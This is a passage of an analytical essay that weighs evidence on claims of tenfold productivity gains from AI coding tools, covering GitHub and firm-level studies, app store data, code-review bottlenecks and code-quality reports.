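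This is the best argument that anybody is getting a tenfold gain, and it doesn't rest only on self-reports, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour accounted for 70 percent of progress in methods instead of half, a 2- to 3-fold acceleration would need only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. Squaring METR's lower estimate of 1.4, instead of 2, gives about 2-fold before Cotra's other adjustments. She calls her own figure very uncertain. Its agreement with the staff's self-reported 12-fold gain is weaker support than it looks, because self-reports have been wrong by large factors before.

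The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used the same kind of evidence when it sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). It relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Gains are unusually likely to appear in such a laboratory, because its staff have models that nobody else can use and can test many of their ideas by running an experiment. Neither METR's capability tests nor an estimate of research pace measures how much working software an ordinary company delivers, or what that software is worth to its customers.

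### Does vibe coding feel as easy as developers say?

Developers often say that working with an agent takes less effort. Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Vibe Paradox* with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Eleven students with programming experience each did two 20-minute sessions, one with Copilot Chat, which proposed changes for them to apply, and one with Cursor's agent, which edited the files itself. They worked on a project of their own in one session and on a web application they had never seen in the other.

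With the agent, participants read code in about a third of their cycles of prompting and checking, compared with about two-thirds with Copilot Chat. They looked at the running app in 83 percent of cycles, compared with 47 percent. Their most common pattern with the agent was to go straight from the prompt to the app without reading anything, which is vibe coding in the strict sense.

Schutz and colleagues estimated mental effort from the ratio between two kinds of brain wave, which rises as people hold more in working memory. The table gives the median for each combination as a multiple of each person's resting level.

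| Project | Tool | Participants with usable EEG | Mental effort relative to rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Copilot Chat | 6 | 2.0 |
| Their own | Cursor's agent | 3 | 2.6 |
| Unfamiliar | Copilot Chat | 5 | 1.3 |
| Unfamiliar | Cursor's agent | 6 | 1.6 |

Participants' effort was higher with the agent on both kinds of project. The difference was largest while they wrote prompts and looked at the app, and smaller while they read. With the agent, they wrote longer requests for bigger changes, then had to work out from the app's behaviour whether the agent had done what they meant. The number of features they completed and tests they passed did not differ significantly between the tools.

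The researchers also compared activity on the left and right sides of the forehead, which other studies have linked to how strongly a person is drawn toward what they are doing. By this measure, participants were drawn toward the work when they used Copilot Chat on their own projects. With the agent, the measure stayed near zero even on their own projects. Schutz and colleagues interpret this as indifference to the outcome, but a reading near zero is weak evidence for any particular state of mind.

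The results are exploratory. Different students used the two tools on each kind of project, so a difference between tools may partly be a difference between students. The highest figure in the table comes from only three students. For these reasons, the researchers described the EEG results without testing their statistical significance. The study compared two ways of working with AI and had no sessions without it, so developers who find vibe coding easier than writing code by hand may still be right.

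## A study of 100,000 GitHub developers: far more code, somewhat more software

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. This group is much larger than the 349 people METR surveyed and more ordinary than Anthropic's staff, who work at a company that makes AI tools. The researchers counted each developer's output at every stage from lines of code to releases. They estimate that three generations of AI tools together led developers to change 17.3 times as many lines of code and publish 1.3 times as many releases.

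### Matching each adopter with a developer from a year earlier

Demirer and colleagues collected the developers' public commits and pull requests up to March 2026. To find out when people started using AI, they added confidential Microsoft records of who used Copilot and when. They dated autocomplete adoption from Copilot subscriptions in 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. Some agents leave public traces. Claude Code reads instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, so they counted a developer's first commit to such a file as adoption, and Copilot's autonomous agent opens pull requests from its own account.

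The analysis of commits covers about 14,000 adopters of autocomplete, 22,500 of interactive agents and 98,500 of autonomous agents. Someone who adopted two tools appears twice. Few people used only autonomous agents, so the researchers split the work of those who used them. They credited autonomous agents with the work in pull requests that an agent had opened, and interactive agents with any growth in the rest.

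People often adopt a tool in the middle of a busy project, so Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted any of the tools and who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier (or in the same week, for tools whose adoption was dated from subscriptions). They chose the developer with the closest number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. They went back a year because developers in 2025 might have been using AI privately, and those who weren't might have been less active for other reasons. But anything else that changed between the two years then counts as an effect of the tool.

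They then compared each adopter's growth with the counterpart's. Suppose an adopter goes from four commits a week to nine, an increase of 125 percent, while the counterpart goes from four to five, an increase of 25 percent. The estimated effect is the difference, 100 percent. The main figures come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting was over. In the 11 weeks before adoption, the two groups' output had moved together, so adopters weren't already pulling ahead.

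### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

The table gives the percentage increase for each generation of tools and the combined multiple.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2 | 741.3 | 658.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 50.8 | 187.0 | 52.4 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 35.9 | 109.1 | 33.6 | 2.8 |
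| Pull requests | 11.0 | 65.5 | 71.8 | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 13.6 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 20.3 | no separate estimate | 1.3 |

The last column adds the three gains to a starting level of 1, which for lines of code gives 1 + 2.282 + 7.413 + 6.583 = 17.3. No other measure has a combined gain above tenfold. The largest of the three gains in lines of code, 741 percent, is for interactive agents, not autonomous ones. It is an 8.4-fold rise, so no generation reached tenfold on its own. Among individual tools, Claude Code did, with a 10.8-fold rise in lines of code, and its adopters published 29 percent more releases.

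The 17.3 is also the least reliable number in the table. The study did not follow any developer's output through all three generations, and the figure depends on adding the gains. If the gains from agents came on top of the gain from autocomplete, it would make more sense to multiply them, which gives a 49-fold total. For releases the choice hardly matters, since adding gives 1.31 and multiplying gives 1.33. The line count includes both additions and deletions, so an agent that writes a file and then rewrites it raises the total without making the program bigger.

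Demirer and colleagues considered whether AI had merely led people to split the same work into more commits. The average commit did not get smaller, which suggests it hadn't. Any splitting would also have inflated the gains in commits and pull requests, whereas the study's point is how quickly the gains shrink.

Releases are the closest of these measures to software delivered, but they are imperfect. For each week, the researchers counted how many of the projects a developer had recently worked on published a release. A release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. The researchers also had to leave out most of the sample because those developers' projects had published nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, so someone who used AI to publish a first program isn't included. On the other hand, a developer who starts contributing to more projects will be connected to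 more releases even if no project publishes more often.

The study gives no separate release figure for autonomous agents because they can't publish releases, and a release can't be divided between a person's work and an agent's. But most of the people behind the 20.3 percent estimate for interactive agents also adopted autonomous agents, so that estimate probably includes some of the effect of both.

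### How much of the gain comes from AI

Demirer and colleagues also applied their method to two tools without AI, to check whether it finds gains where there should be none. The tools were GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra features for collaboration, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any computer. Docker may well make developers more productive, so they treated its measured effect as an upper limit on the method's bias.

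| Tool adopted | Lines of code | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Pro | 179 percent more | 14 percent more | 8 percent more |
| Docker | 183 percent more | 23 percent more | 12 percent more |
| Autocomplete | 228 percent more | 36 percent more | 10 percent more |
| Interactive agents | 741 percent more | 109 percent more | 20 percent more |

Interactive agents had much larger effects on lines and commits than the non-AI tools did. But autocomplete adopters published about as many extra releases as people who started using Docker, so Demirer and colleagues' conclusion that AI has much larger effects than the other tools at every stage doesn't hold for autocomplete. The estimated increase in lines was nearly threefold for both non-AI tools, so a large rise in lines is weak evidence that AI had an effect.

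Subtracting Docker's 12 percent from the 20 percent for interactive agents leaves 8 points, which is within the margin of error. This probably subtracts too much, because Docker may itself help people publish software, and some of the developers who adopted it in 2025 were probably using AI too. If the comparison is otherwise sound, interactive agents therefore likely increased releases by between 8 and 20 percent.

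The averages also hide large differences between developers, because the researchers average each person's percentage change, giving someone who rarely programs the same weight as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but their combined commits rise by only 11 percent, from 101 to 112. Demirer and colleagues chose this method because it reflects the experience of a typical user.

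The appendix divides developers into ten equal groups by their output before adoption. With interactive agents, the most productive tenth on each measure made 12 percent more commits and opened 9 percent more pull requests, but changed 3 percent fewer lines of code. Their number of releases did not change. The least productive tenth changed more than 130 times as many lines with the agents as without them. Leaving out the top and bottom tenths reduces the average gain in lines from 741 percent to between 400 and 460 percent, but barely affects the averages for commits and pull requests. The developers who were already producing a lot, and who are closest to the professionals in the tenfold claim, gained the least.

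### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which software passes through six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. At each stage, a person has to work on the output of the previous one, such as by reviewing it or deciding how it fits together. If AI multiplies the output of the early stages, the later ones limit how much more software is released.

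At each stage the two inputs combine through a formula economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is very high, plenty of code can make up for a lack of review. If it is zero, extra code is useless without extra review, just as an extra left shoe is useless without a right one. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to the zero case.

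A simplified version with one stage shows what this means. Let *X* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort spent on it and *Y* the output, and give the two inputs equal weight. The exponent in the formula is (elasticity − 1) / elasticity, which for 0.25 is −3:

*Y* = (0.5 × *X*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

With *X* = 1 and *H* = 1, output is 1. If AI doubles the code and human effort stays at 1, the bracket is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and output is 1.21. With ten times the code, the bracket is 0.5005 and output is 1.26. As *X* grows without limit, its term vanishes and output approaches 0.5^(−1/3), which is also 1.26 when rounded, so more code alone can raise output by at most 26 percent.

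The result depends heavily on the elasticity, as the same calculation with other values shows:

| Elasticity | Output with twice the code | With ten times the code | With unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.55 | 8.00 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up. The weak-link model with an elasticity of 0.25 therefore predicts smaller gains than Amdahl's law. One reason is that it keeps human effort at each stage fixed. In the model, a developer who saves three hours of typing can't spend them on reviewing, though she could in real life.

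The version that Demirer and colleagues fitted to their data has all six stages and gives the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75. With autocomplete's 228 percent increase in lines of code, it predicts 9.1 percent more releases, close to the 10.2 percent they observed. With infinitely many lines, it predicts only 9.5 percent more. Under these assumptions, by 2022 faster typing had already produced nearly all the extra releases it could.

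With interactive agents, releases rose by 20 percent, compared with the increase of about 9 percent that the model predicts from the extra lines of code. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help directly with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a pull request.

The researchers call their model highly stylised and their estimate of 0.25 suggestive. The estimate is based on only five figures for the effect of autocomplete, on measures ranging from files to releases, and depends on the assumption that the elasticity is the same at every stage. Developers who adopted Docker also showed large gains in lines of code and small gains in releases, so part of the pattern may be unrelated to AI.

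The computer scientist Murat Demirbas, reviewing the paper on his blog, doubted that programming works like a production line, since a single commit can easily change fifty files. He still found the results useful and reanalyzed them with Amdahl's law, using the increase in commits as the speedup in coding and the increase in releases as the overall speedup. For each generation of tools, this implied that AI was speeding up about 35 percent of the work, which would limit the overall gain to about 1.5-fold. The 35 percent figure is close to Bain's estimate of coding's share of the work, although commits per week are only a rough measure of coding speed.

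### If agents take over the later stages

Both limits assume that people keep doing the later stages at the old speed. In the one-stage example, ten times the code gives an output of 1.26. If a better tool also doubles how much a person can review, so that *H* = 2, output rises to 2.51. Once code is plentiful, almost all further gains in output have to come from raising *H*.

There is some evidence that this has begun. Autonomous agents raised commits by 34 percent but pull requests by 72 percent, probably because they open pull requests themselves. Weekly commits by Claude Code's earliest adopters also rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By contrast, the gain from autocomplete stayed flat in 2022, while its model was unchanged. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the gain from interactive agents grew over time more because the models improved than because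 developers had more practice.

The main estimates can't reflect much of that progress. The analysis of most agents stops in early February 2026, so only people who had adopted an agent by early September 2025 could contribute to weeks 21 to 30. Models have improved greatly since, and developers such as those at OpenClaw now have agents review code as well as write it.

Demirer expects AI to ease some of the bottlenecks. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, he recommends making teams smaller and moving people to later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining products. He says AI can reduce the bureaucracy around approvals but helps less where a process depends on technical or institutional knowledge. The models in METR's first trial also lacked such knowledge.

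Demirbas's calculation gives reason to doubt that the bottleneck has moved far. If agents were taking over later stages, the share of work that AI speeds up should have grown from one generation to the next, but he estimates that it went from 35 percent to 32 and then 36. The last estimate is the least certain because there is no separate release figure for autonomous agents.

### More apps, no more users

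A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. Where possible, they used repeated snapshots of each store's catalogue from 2020 to May 2026, because stores delete apps and a single recent list would undercount older ones.

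Developers published between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Monthly releases on Google Play fell from more than 120,000 in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge.

For the three larger stores, the researchers added up the use that each month's new apps got in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and installations on the other two. The totals were flat or falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten users rose from 18 to 31 percent.

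Estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower are consistent with this. According to MacStories' *App Store Chaos* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, the number of new App Store apps grew by 30 percent in 2025 to about 600,000. About 560,000 more appeared in the first half of 2026, double the number in the same period a year earlier. Downloads grew by 3 percent in 2025 and 2 percent in the first half of 2026. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) links the surge in new apps to vibe coding becoming more accessible. MacStories warns that Sensor Tower extrapolates from incomplete data. It also notes that the App Store gained 890,000 new apps in 2016, long before AI coding tools, so 2026 is on course for a record, but not one far above earlier levels.

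There are two possible explanations for why use hasn't risen. The new apps may be worse, because AI helps more with writing code than with testing, polishing and working out what people want. Or they may be as good as the old ones but hard to find, because people have limited attention and stores can only put so many apps at the top of a search. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which is right. If the second is right, developers are producing more good software, but the market has little room for it. In either case, the gain in value is small so far, as far as ratings and downloads reflect value.

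Three months is also a short time for an app to find users. And an app that someone makes for their own use can be very useful to them without being popular. Karpathy's weekend projects were of this kind.

### Judge's missing flood

In September 2025, before most of this surge, the developer Mike Judge argued from the lack of new software that AI coding tools don't work. If developers were so productive, he asked, "where is the flood of shovelware?", meaning cheap software produced in bulk. He thought there should be 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam, the main store for computer games. According to OSnews' *Vibecoding*, he found no sign of a flood in figures for app stores, Steam, GitHub and registrations of new web addresses.

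The argument is a good one because it doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of their own speed. But Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools were becoming useful. He turned out to be right about the timing. By February 2026 the podcaster Jerod Santo, who had found Judge's question compelling a few months earlier, was writing *The shovelware cometh*. On Steam, PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* counted 1,811 idle games, which mostly play themselves, in roughly the first eight months of 2026, compared with 647 in all of 2024. PC Gamer thinks developers made most of the 2026 games with generative AI.

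So Judge was wrong to conclude that the tools don't work, but his test still counts against the tenfold claim. Monthly releases have risen about two- to threefold on Apple's store since early 2025, and by less than half on Google Play. These increases overstate the gain per developer, because some of the new apps come from people who had never made one before. MacStories has noticed many new developers who contact it only after their app is on sale. Their first apps are a real gain, but they don't show that experienced developers have become more productive.

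The test can't rule out a large gain elsewhere, because most professional developers work on existing products or a company's internal software rather than publishing new apps. Demirer and colleagues list the lack of data on such software among their study's main limits, along with having only indirect evidence of quality. Their GitHub data cover only public projects. Using internal figures from GitHub, they found they could identify about 24 percent of the people using its autonomous agent in November 2025. The rest used it only on private code.

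### Cursor's data from companies

Companies that use Cursor provide some evidence about this private work. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago (and not the Sarkar who studied videos of vibe coding), analysed the records of tens of thousands of Cursor users. Schulz's report for Cursor, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, says that companies merged 39 percent more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default. Cursor chose the date of the change, so the result is less likely to reflect developers adopting a tool just as they got busy.

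The 39 percent increase is within the range Demirer and colleagues found for interactive agents, from 21 percent more pull requests with Copilot's agent to 146 percent more with Claude Code. It counts merged pull requests, so the extra code at least passed whatever review the companies require, but it doesn't measure how many more features reached customers. If the gains shrink in the same proportion between pull requests and releases as they did on GitHub, where a 65 percent increase became 20 percent, the companies would have made about 12 percent more releases.

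Nearly two-thirds of the first messages in a conversation asked for code, according to LeadDev, but Sarkar also found that experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan or an explanation. In a later study of 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, Sarkar and a Cursor researcher found that better models increased the demand for AI, as Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*. Demirer and colleagues cite the study's estimate that weekly messages to the agent rose by 44 percent after the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly for more complex tasks. People can use the agent more without an equal rise in what they deliver.

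Cursor published its own usage figures in June 2026. Tech Times' *Cursor's 18-Month Data Shows Vibe Coding's Real State* (2026) reports that developers were writing code about twice as fast as a year before. The top 1 percent produced 46 times as many lines as the median user but only 15 times as many merged commits, so the gap is smaller for merged commits than for lines, as the gains were on GitHub. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* puts the median at about 700 AI-generated lines a week and the 90th percentile at close to 9,000.

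A gap of more than tenfold between users is a difference between people, like those Sackman and colleagues measured in 1968, so it doesn't by itself support the tenfold claim. The heaviest users may have written far more code than the median before they had AI. Cursor, which sells the tool, has no figures for the same people's output without it.

Cursor also found that 81 percent of the AI code that developers accepted was still there an hour later, up from 76 percent at the start of the year. Tech Times takes this as a sign that more of the code survives review, but an hour is too short to show that, because colleagues often take longer to look at a pull request. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), by He, Miller and colleagues, is a better source on lasting quality. It found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor moved faster in the short term, and that their code became more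 complex in the long term.

Autonomous agents often needed guidance to produce code that developers merged. In June 2026, according to Cursor, about a third of conversations with a single user message led to a pull request, and developers merged 67 percent of those. With 12 or more messages, more than four in five conversations led to a pull request, and developers merged 59 percent. So roughly one in five single-message requests ended in merged code, compared with about half of the long conversations. The median pull request on Cursor has also more than doubled in size since the first week of January, which gives reviewers much more to read.

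## A study of 718 firms: the extra code waits for review

Cursor's data on companies' private code stopped at the merged pull request. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard economists, follows such code further. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, to compare the code people wrote with the tasks their employers had planned. The records cover about 300 million events, such as commits and calendar meetings, from roughly 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

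After firms adopted agents, their developers wrote about 30 percent more code, but the firms did not finish measurably more work. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. In November 2026 they revised the paper with data up to August, and the new estimates are more compatible with a gain in finished work.

### Comparing firms on the same dates

Like Demirer and colleagues, Chen and Stratton use difference-in-differences, which subtracts a comparison group's growth from the adopters' growth. Here the adopters are whole firms, and the design is "staggered" because they adopted in different months, which gives many such comparisons instead of one.

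The comparison firm should be one that has not yet adopted agents. If it had adopted them six months earlier, its output might still be rising because of them, and subtracting that rise would understate the effect.

The method assumes that both firms would have changed at the same rate without AI. Chen and Stratton defend this by arguing that software purchases go through pilots, security checks and legal approval, and that how long these take has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. This is plausible, but a firm about to expand might complete these steps faster. The design also avoids a weakness of Demirer and colleagues' study, which compared adopters with developers from the year before. Chen and Stratton compare both firms over the same months, so a general change in the industry cancels out.

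The estimates cover whole firms, including engineers who never used the new tool. If half the engineers use an agent and each writes 60 percent more code, the firm writes 30 percent more. Chen and Stratton give this as the likely reason the coding gains they found are at the low end of recent research. It can't explain why finished work grew less than code, because including non-users lowers the measured gains in both.

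### More code, and not much more finished work

The older AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat, had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12 percent, commits by 9 percent and pull requests by 5 percent, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, and added 1,494 lines of code per worker a month to a base of 5,017.

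Chen and Stratton measured finished work with Jira, a program in which teams list planned tasks, called issues, and group them into larger projects, called epics. A team resolves an issue once the code for it is running for users. The numbers of resolved issues and epics both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but chance could explain the rise. The largest increase compatible with the data was 12 percent.

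Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) examines the November version, which covers 655 firms. The two versions give the following estimates for agents.

| Change after adopting agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30 percent more | 44 percent more |
| Pull requests | 23 percent more | 35.7 percent more |
| Time in review | 49 percent longer | 56.1 percent longer |
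| Comments per pull request | 35 percent more | 38.6 percent more |
| Resolved issues | no significant change, at most 12 percent more | 13.7 percent more, borderline significance |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the top of the range estimated from the older data. Better models may be the reason, since the new data run five months longer, but the sample also changed. Either way, the study is now better summarized as finding about 14 percent more finished work from about 36 percent more pull requests, rather than no more finished work, though the 14 percent is still uncertain.

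A firm could also benefit by doing the same work with fewer people, so Chen and Stratton looked at employment and found no significant change. Their data rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total staff or 13.8 percent in engineers. A team that became ten times as productive could deliver the same amount with 90 percent fewer engineers.

If AI let teams put more into each issue, a count of issues would miss the growth. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would take over each issue, and found that the average predicted length did not change. But the prediction would probably be the same for a polished feature and a bare one that fits the same description. Unplanned work, such as a script an engineer makes for herself, may also never get an issue. If anything, these two problems mean that the study understates what agents add. An issue also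 counts as resolved whether or not customers wanted the feature, so the count measures software delivered and can't settle the value gain.

### Too much code, poorer drafts or stricter rules

Reviews might take longer simply because there is more to review. *Queue & AI* (2026) makes the general case that faster drafting can lengthen the queue at the next stage, and a textbook formula shows how much. If a team can review *m* pull requests a day and *a* arrive, at irregular intervals, the average time from submission to decision is

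1 / (*m* − *a*)

With *m* = 10 and *a* = 6, a pull request takes a quarter of a day. If arrivals rise by 23 percent to 7.38 a day, it takes 0.38 days, about 53 percent longer. So the extra pull requests could account for the whole 49 percent increase in review time if reviewers were previously busy about 60 percent of the time. If they had been busy 80 percent of the time, the same rise would have made a pull request take more than twelve times as long.

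But firms also put more people on review. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, the share of workers who review code rose by 14 percent. If the number of engineers stayed the same, each reviewer had only about 8 percent more pull requests. Reviewers also commented more on each one, which is hard to explain by overload alone. In the November data, the time a reviewer spent actively reviewing rose by 58.5 percent, nearly as much as waiting time, which rose by 59.9 percent. A longer queue explains the increase in waiting time much better than the increase in reviewing time.

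Poorer drafts would explain both. Before agents, reviewers asked for changes on 13 percent of pull requests, and afterwards on about 25 percent. Pull requests did not get significantly bigger, so reviewers were not just finding more because they had more lines to read. Out of 100 pull requests, 87 used to pass without a request for changes. With agents there are 123, of which about 92 pass. The number that go through cleanly has risen by only 6 percent, which is close to the small rise in finished work. (This treats the average effects as if they came from a single firm, and developers do eventually merge many of the pull requests that reviewers send back.)

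Pipeline Mag concludes from this that the draft is the bottleneck, and that adding reviewers treats the wrong problem. Chen and Stratton do not go that far, and they have no direct measure of draft quality. In their model, AI can change both the amount and the quality of what reaches reviewers, and if quality is the problem, only better AI will fix it. The November data provide a weak test of that, because they include several more months, with newer models. Reviewers' comments per pull request had not fallen.

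Stricter rules may also explain some of the delay. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. The only senior engineer who could approve changes on the project looked at the junior's work about once a week. A rule like this lengthens reviews even if the code is as good as before, and it could also raise the number of requested changes, because a senior engineer is likely to notice more.

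This comes from one of 21 interviews, so it is hard to know how many firms did the same. Pipeline Mag points out that Demirer and colleagues also saw gains fade between commits and releases on GitHub, where an employer's approval rule should matter less. Such rules are therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. But this doesn't show whether poor drafts or fussier reviewers are responsible. Testing that would take an experiment in which reviewers judge code without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote it.

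The volume of code probably lengthened the wait, and something about the drafts, or about how carefully people read them, probably lengthened the review itself. Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams respond to a flood of code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Firms in the study spent 22.7 percent less labour on coding and 43.4 percent more on review. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff still cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is a poor measure of outages.

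### Can firms speed up review?

Hiring won't quickly solve the problem. In the November data, 82.8 percent of reviews came from someone who already knew that part of the code, and a new employee takes time to learn it. The weak-link model of Demirer and colleagues keeps human effort at each stage fixed, but these firms moved people into review, which still slowed down.

Firms could also let AI review the code. Nearly 80 percent of the firms in the study had AI review tools by March 2026, but these tools wrote only 23.3 percent of review comments and appeared on 10.8 percent of pull requests. The study therefore provides little evidence of what would happen if firms relied on AI reviewers, as the OpenClaw developers do.

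Other companies may be further along. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47 percent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, and 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI reviewer and so benefits if people see review as the problem. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that "review is the only gate left", because product managers no longer ration engineers' time before coding starts.

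Chen and Stratton run their model forward five years to estimate how much the speed of review matters. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent (1.6-fold) by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent (4.4-fold). The exact figures are unreliable because the simulation projects five years ahead from only a few years of data, but even the favourable case falls well short of tenfold.

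Woodruff worries about how managers will react to the larger number. They can make review faster with smaller changes and better tests, or raise the limit below which changes merge automatically. Both look the same on a chart of approval times, but only the second brings firms closer to vibe coding in the strict sense.

### Why Jellyfish found a doubling

Jellyfish's own analysis of similar records found a much larger gain than the 23 percent increase in pull requests that Chen and Stratton estimated. The heaviest adopters of AI merged 2.2 pull requests per engineer a week, against 1.12 for the comparison firms. ZenML's *Large-Scale Analysis of AI Coding Tool Adoption and Productivity Impact* (2025) summarises an earlier version, which covered 20 million pull requests. That version found about the same twofold gain for companies that fully adopted AI, along with a 24 percent cut in the time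 from starting a change to finishing it.

The two results can both be right, because a comparison between firms at one moment includes every difference that existed before AI. For example, a startup that uses AI heavily might go from 2.0 merged pull requests per engineer per week to 2.2 after adopting agents, while a bank that hardly uses AI goes from 1.1 to 1.12. The startup now merges almost twice as many as the bank, but its own gain is 10 percent. The bank's rate may be lower because it has slower approvals, older code or a habit of bundling work into bigger pull requests. Frequent shipping can also lead to more AI use, since a team that ships often has more occasions to use the tools.

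Following firms over time removes these differences, provided that they don't change. *AI Coding Tools* describes a study of 400 companies from November 2024 to February 2026, in which AI use among developers rose by 65 percent and pull requests by 10 percent. Many of these developers were already using AI at the start, so the 10 percent is not its full effect. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how many pull requests the same companies would have merged if AI use hadn't risen.

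Jellyfish sells a product for measuring the effect of AI on engineering, so it has reason to want the subject to look important. It also announced a partnership with Augment Code, which makes AI coding tools, in a press release (Jellyfish, 2026). Jellyfish still publicised the less flattering result from an early version of the Harvard paper, based on 500 companies, under a headline asking where the business impact was. It said then that code quality appeared not to be suffering, which seems at odds with the later finding about requested changes. Jellyfish's agreement with Chen and Stratton let it check the manuscript only for proprietary information.

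In one of its own experiments, Jellyfish turned on Cursor's AI reviewer, Bugbot, for 18 of its engineers. They wrote no more code than before but changed how they shipped it, and their pull requests more than doubled. Jellyfish warned that more pull requests do not automatically mean more productivity.

Faros AI, a competitor of Jellyfish, compared teams instead of firms. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) gives the results of Faros's 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams with heavy AI use merged 98 percent more pull requests and completed 21 percent more tasks. Their reviews took 91 percent longer, their average pull request was 154 percent bigger, and they had 9 percent more bugs. At the company level, Faros found no measurable improvement in how often or how reliably software reached users.

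Faros's data have the same weakness as Jellyfish's, because teams that embrace AI may differ in other ways from teams that don't. They also conflict with Chen and Stratton on the size of pull requests, which stayed the same at the Harvard study's firms. But the gap between pull requests and finished tasks is similar in both, and a company selling AI analytics has no obvious reason to invent it.

### Does the code get worse?

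DORA, a research team at Google, surveys technology workers every year about how their organisations deliver software. Of the nearly 5,000 people in its 2025 survey, 90 percent used AI at work and more than 80 percent said it had made them more productive, according to Scientific American. DORA also asks how quickly changes reach users (throughput) and how rarely they fail and need urgent repair (stability). In 2024 it linked more AI use with lower throughput and lower stability. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) notes that by 2025 AI use was linked with higher throughput, but still with lower stability.

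The change in throughput fits the other evidence that tools improved during that year. Google sells AI models, so a finding that AI use is associated with less stable software is against its interest. But these are correlations between people's answers, and an organisation in a hurry might both adopt AI early and often break its software.

GitClear, which sells code analysis for measuring developers' work, classified 211 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2024. Copied and pasted lines rose from 8.3 percent of changes in 2021 to 12.3 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share of lines that developers had moved, usually to tidy code for reuse, fell from about a quarter to under a tenth. Duplicated code is harder to maintain, because a bug in one copy is usually in the others. GitClear can't tell which lines AI wrote, so its case that AI caused these changes rests on their timing.

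CodeRabbit ran its own reviewer on 470 open-source pull requests in late 2025. It counted an average of 10.83 problems in those written with AI, about 1.7 times the 6.45 in those written without it. CodeRabbit sells AI reviewers, so it has an interest in that result. Some of the pull requests it classed as human probably contained unlabelled AI code, which would make the true gap larger.

Waydev, which also sells developer analytics, measured how much AI code lasts. It found that developers accept 80 to 90 percent of the code at first but that only 10 to 30 percent survives later revisions, according to *AI coding tools boost output but increase code churn, analytics show*. Developers also rewrite their own code, so it is hard to say how bad this is without a figure for human code.

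### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

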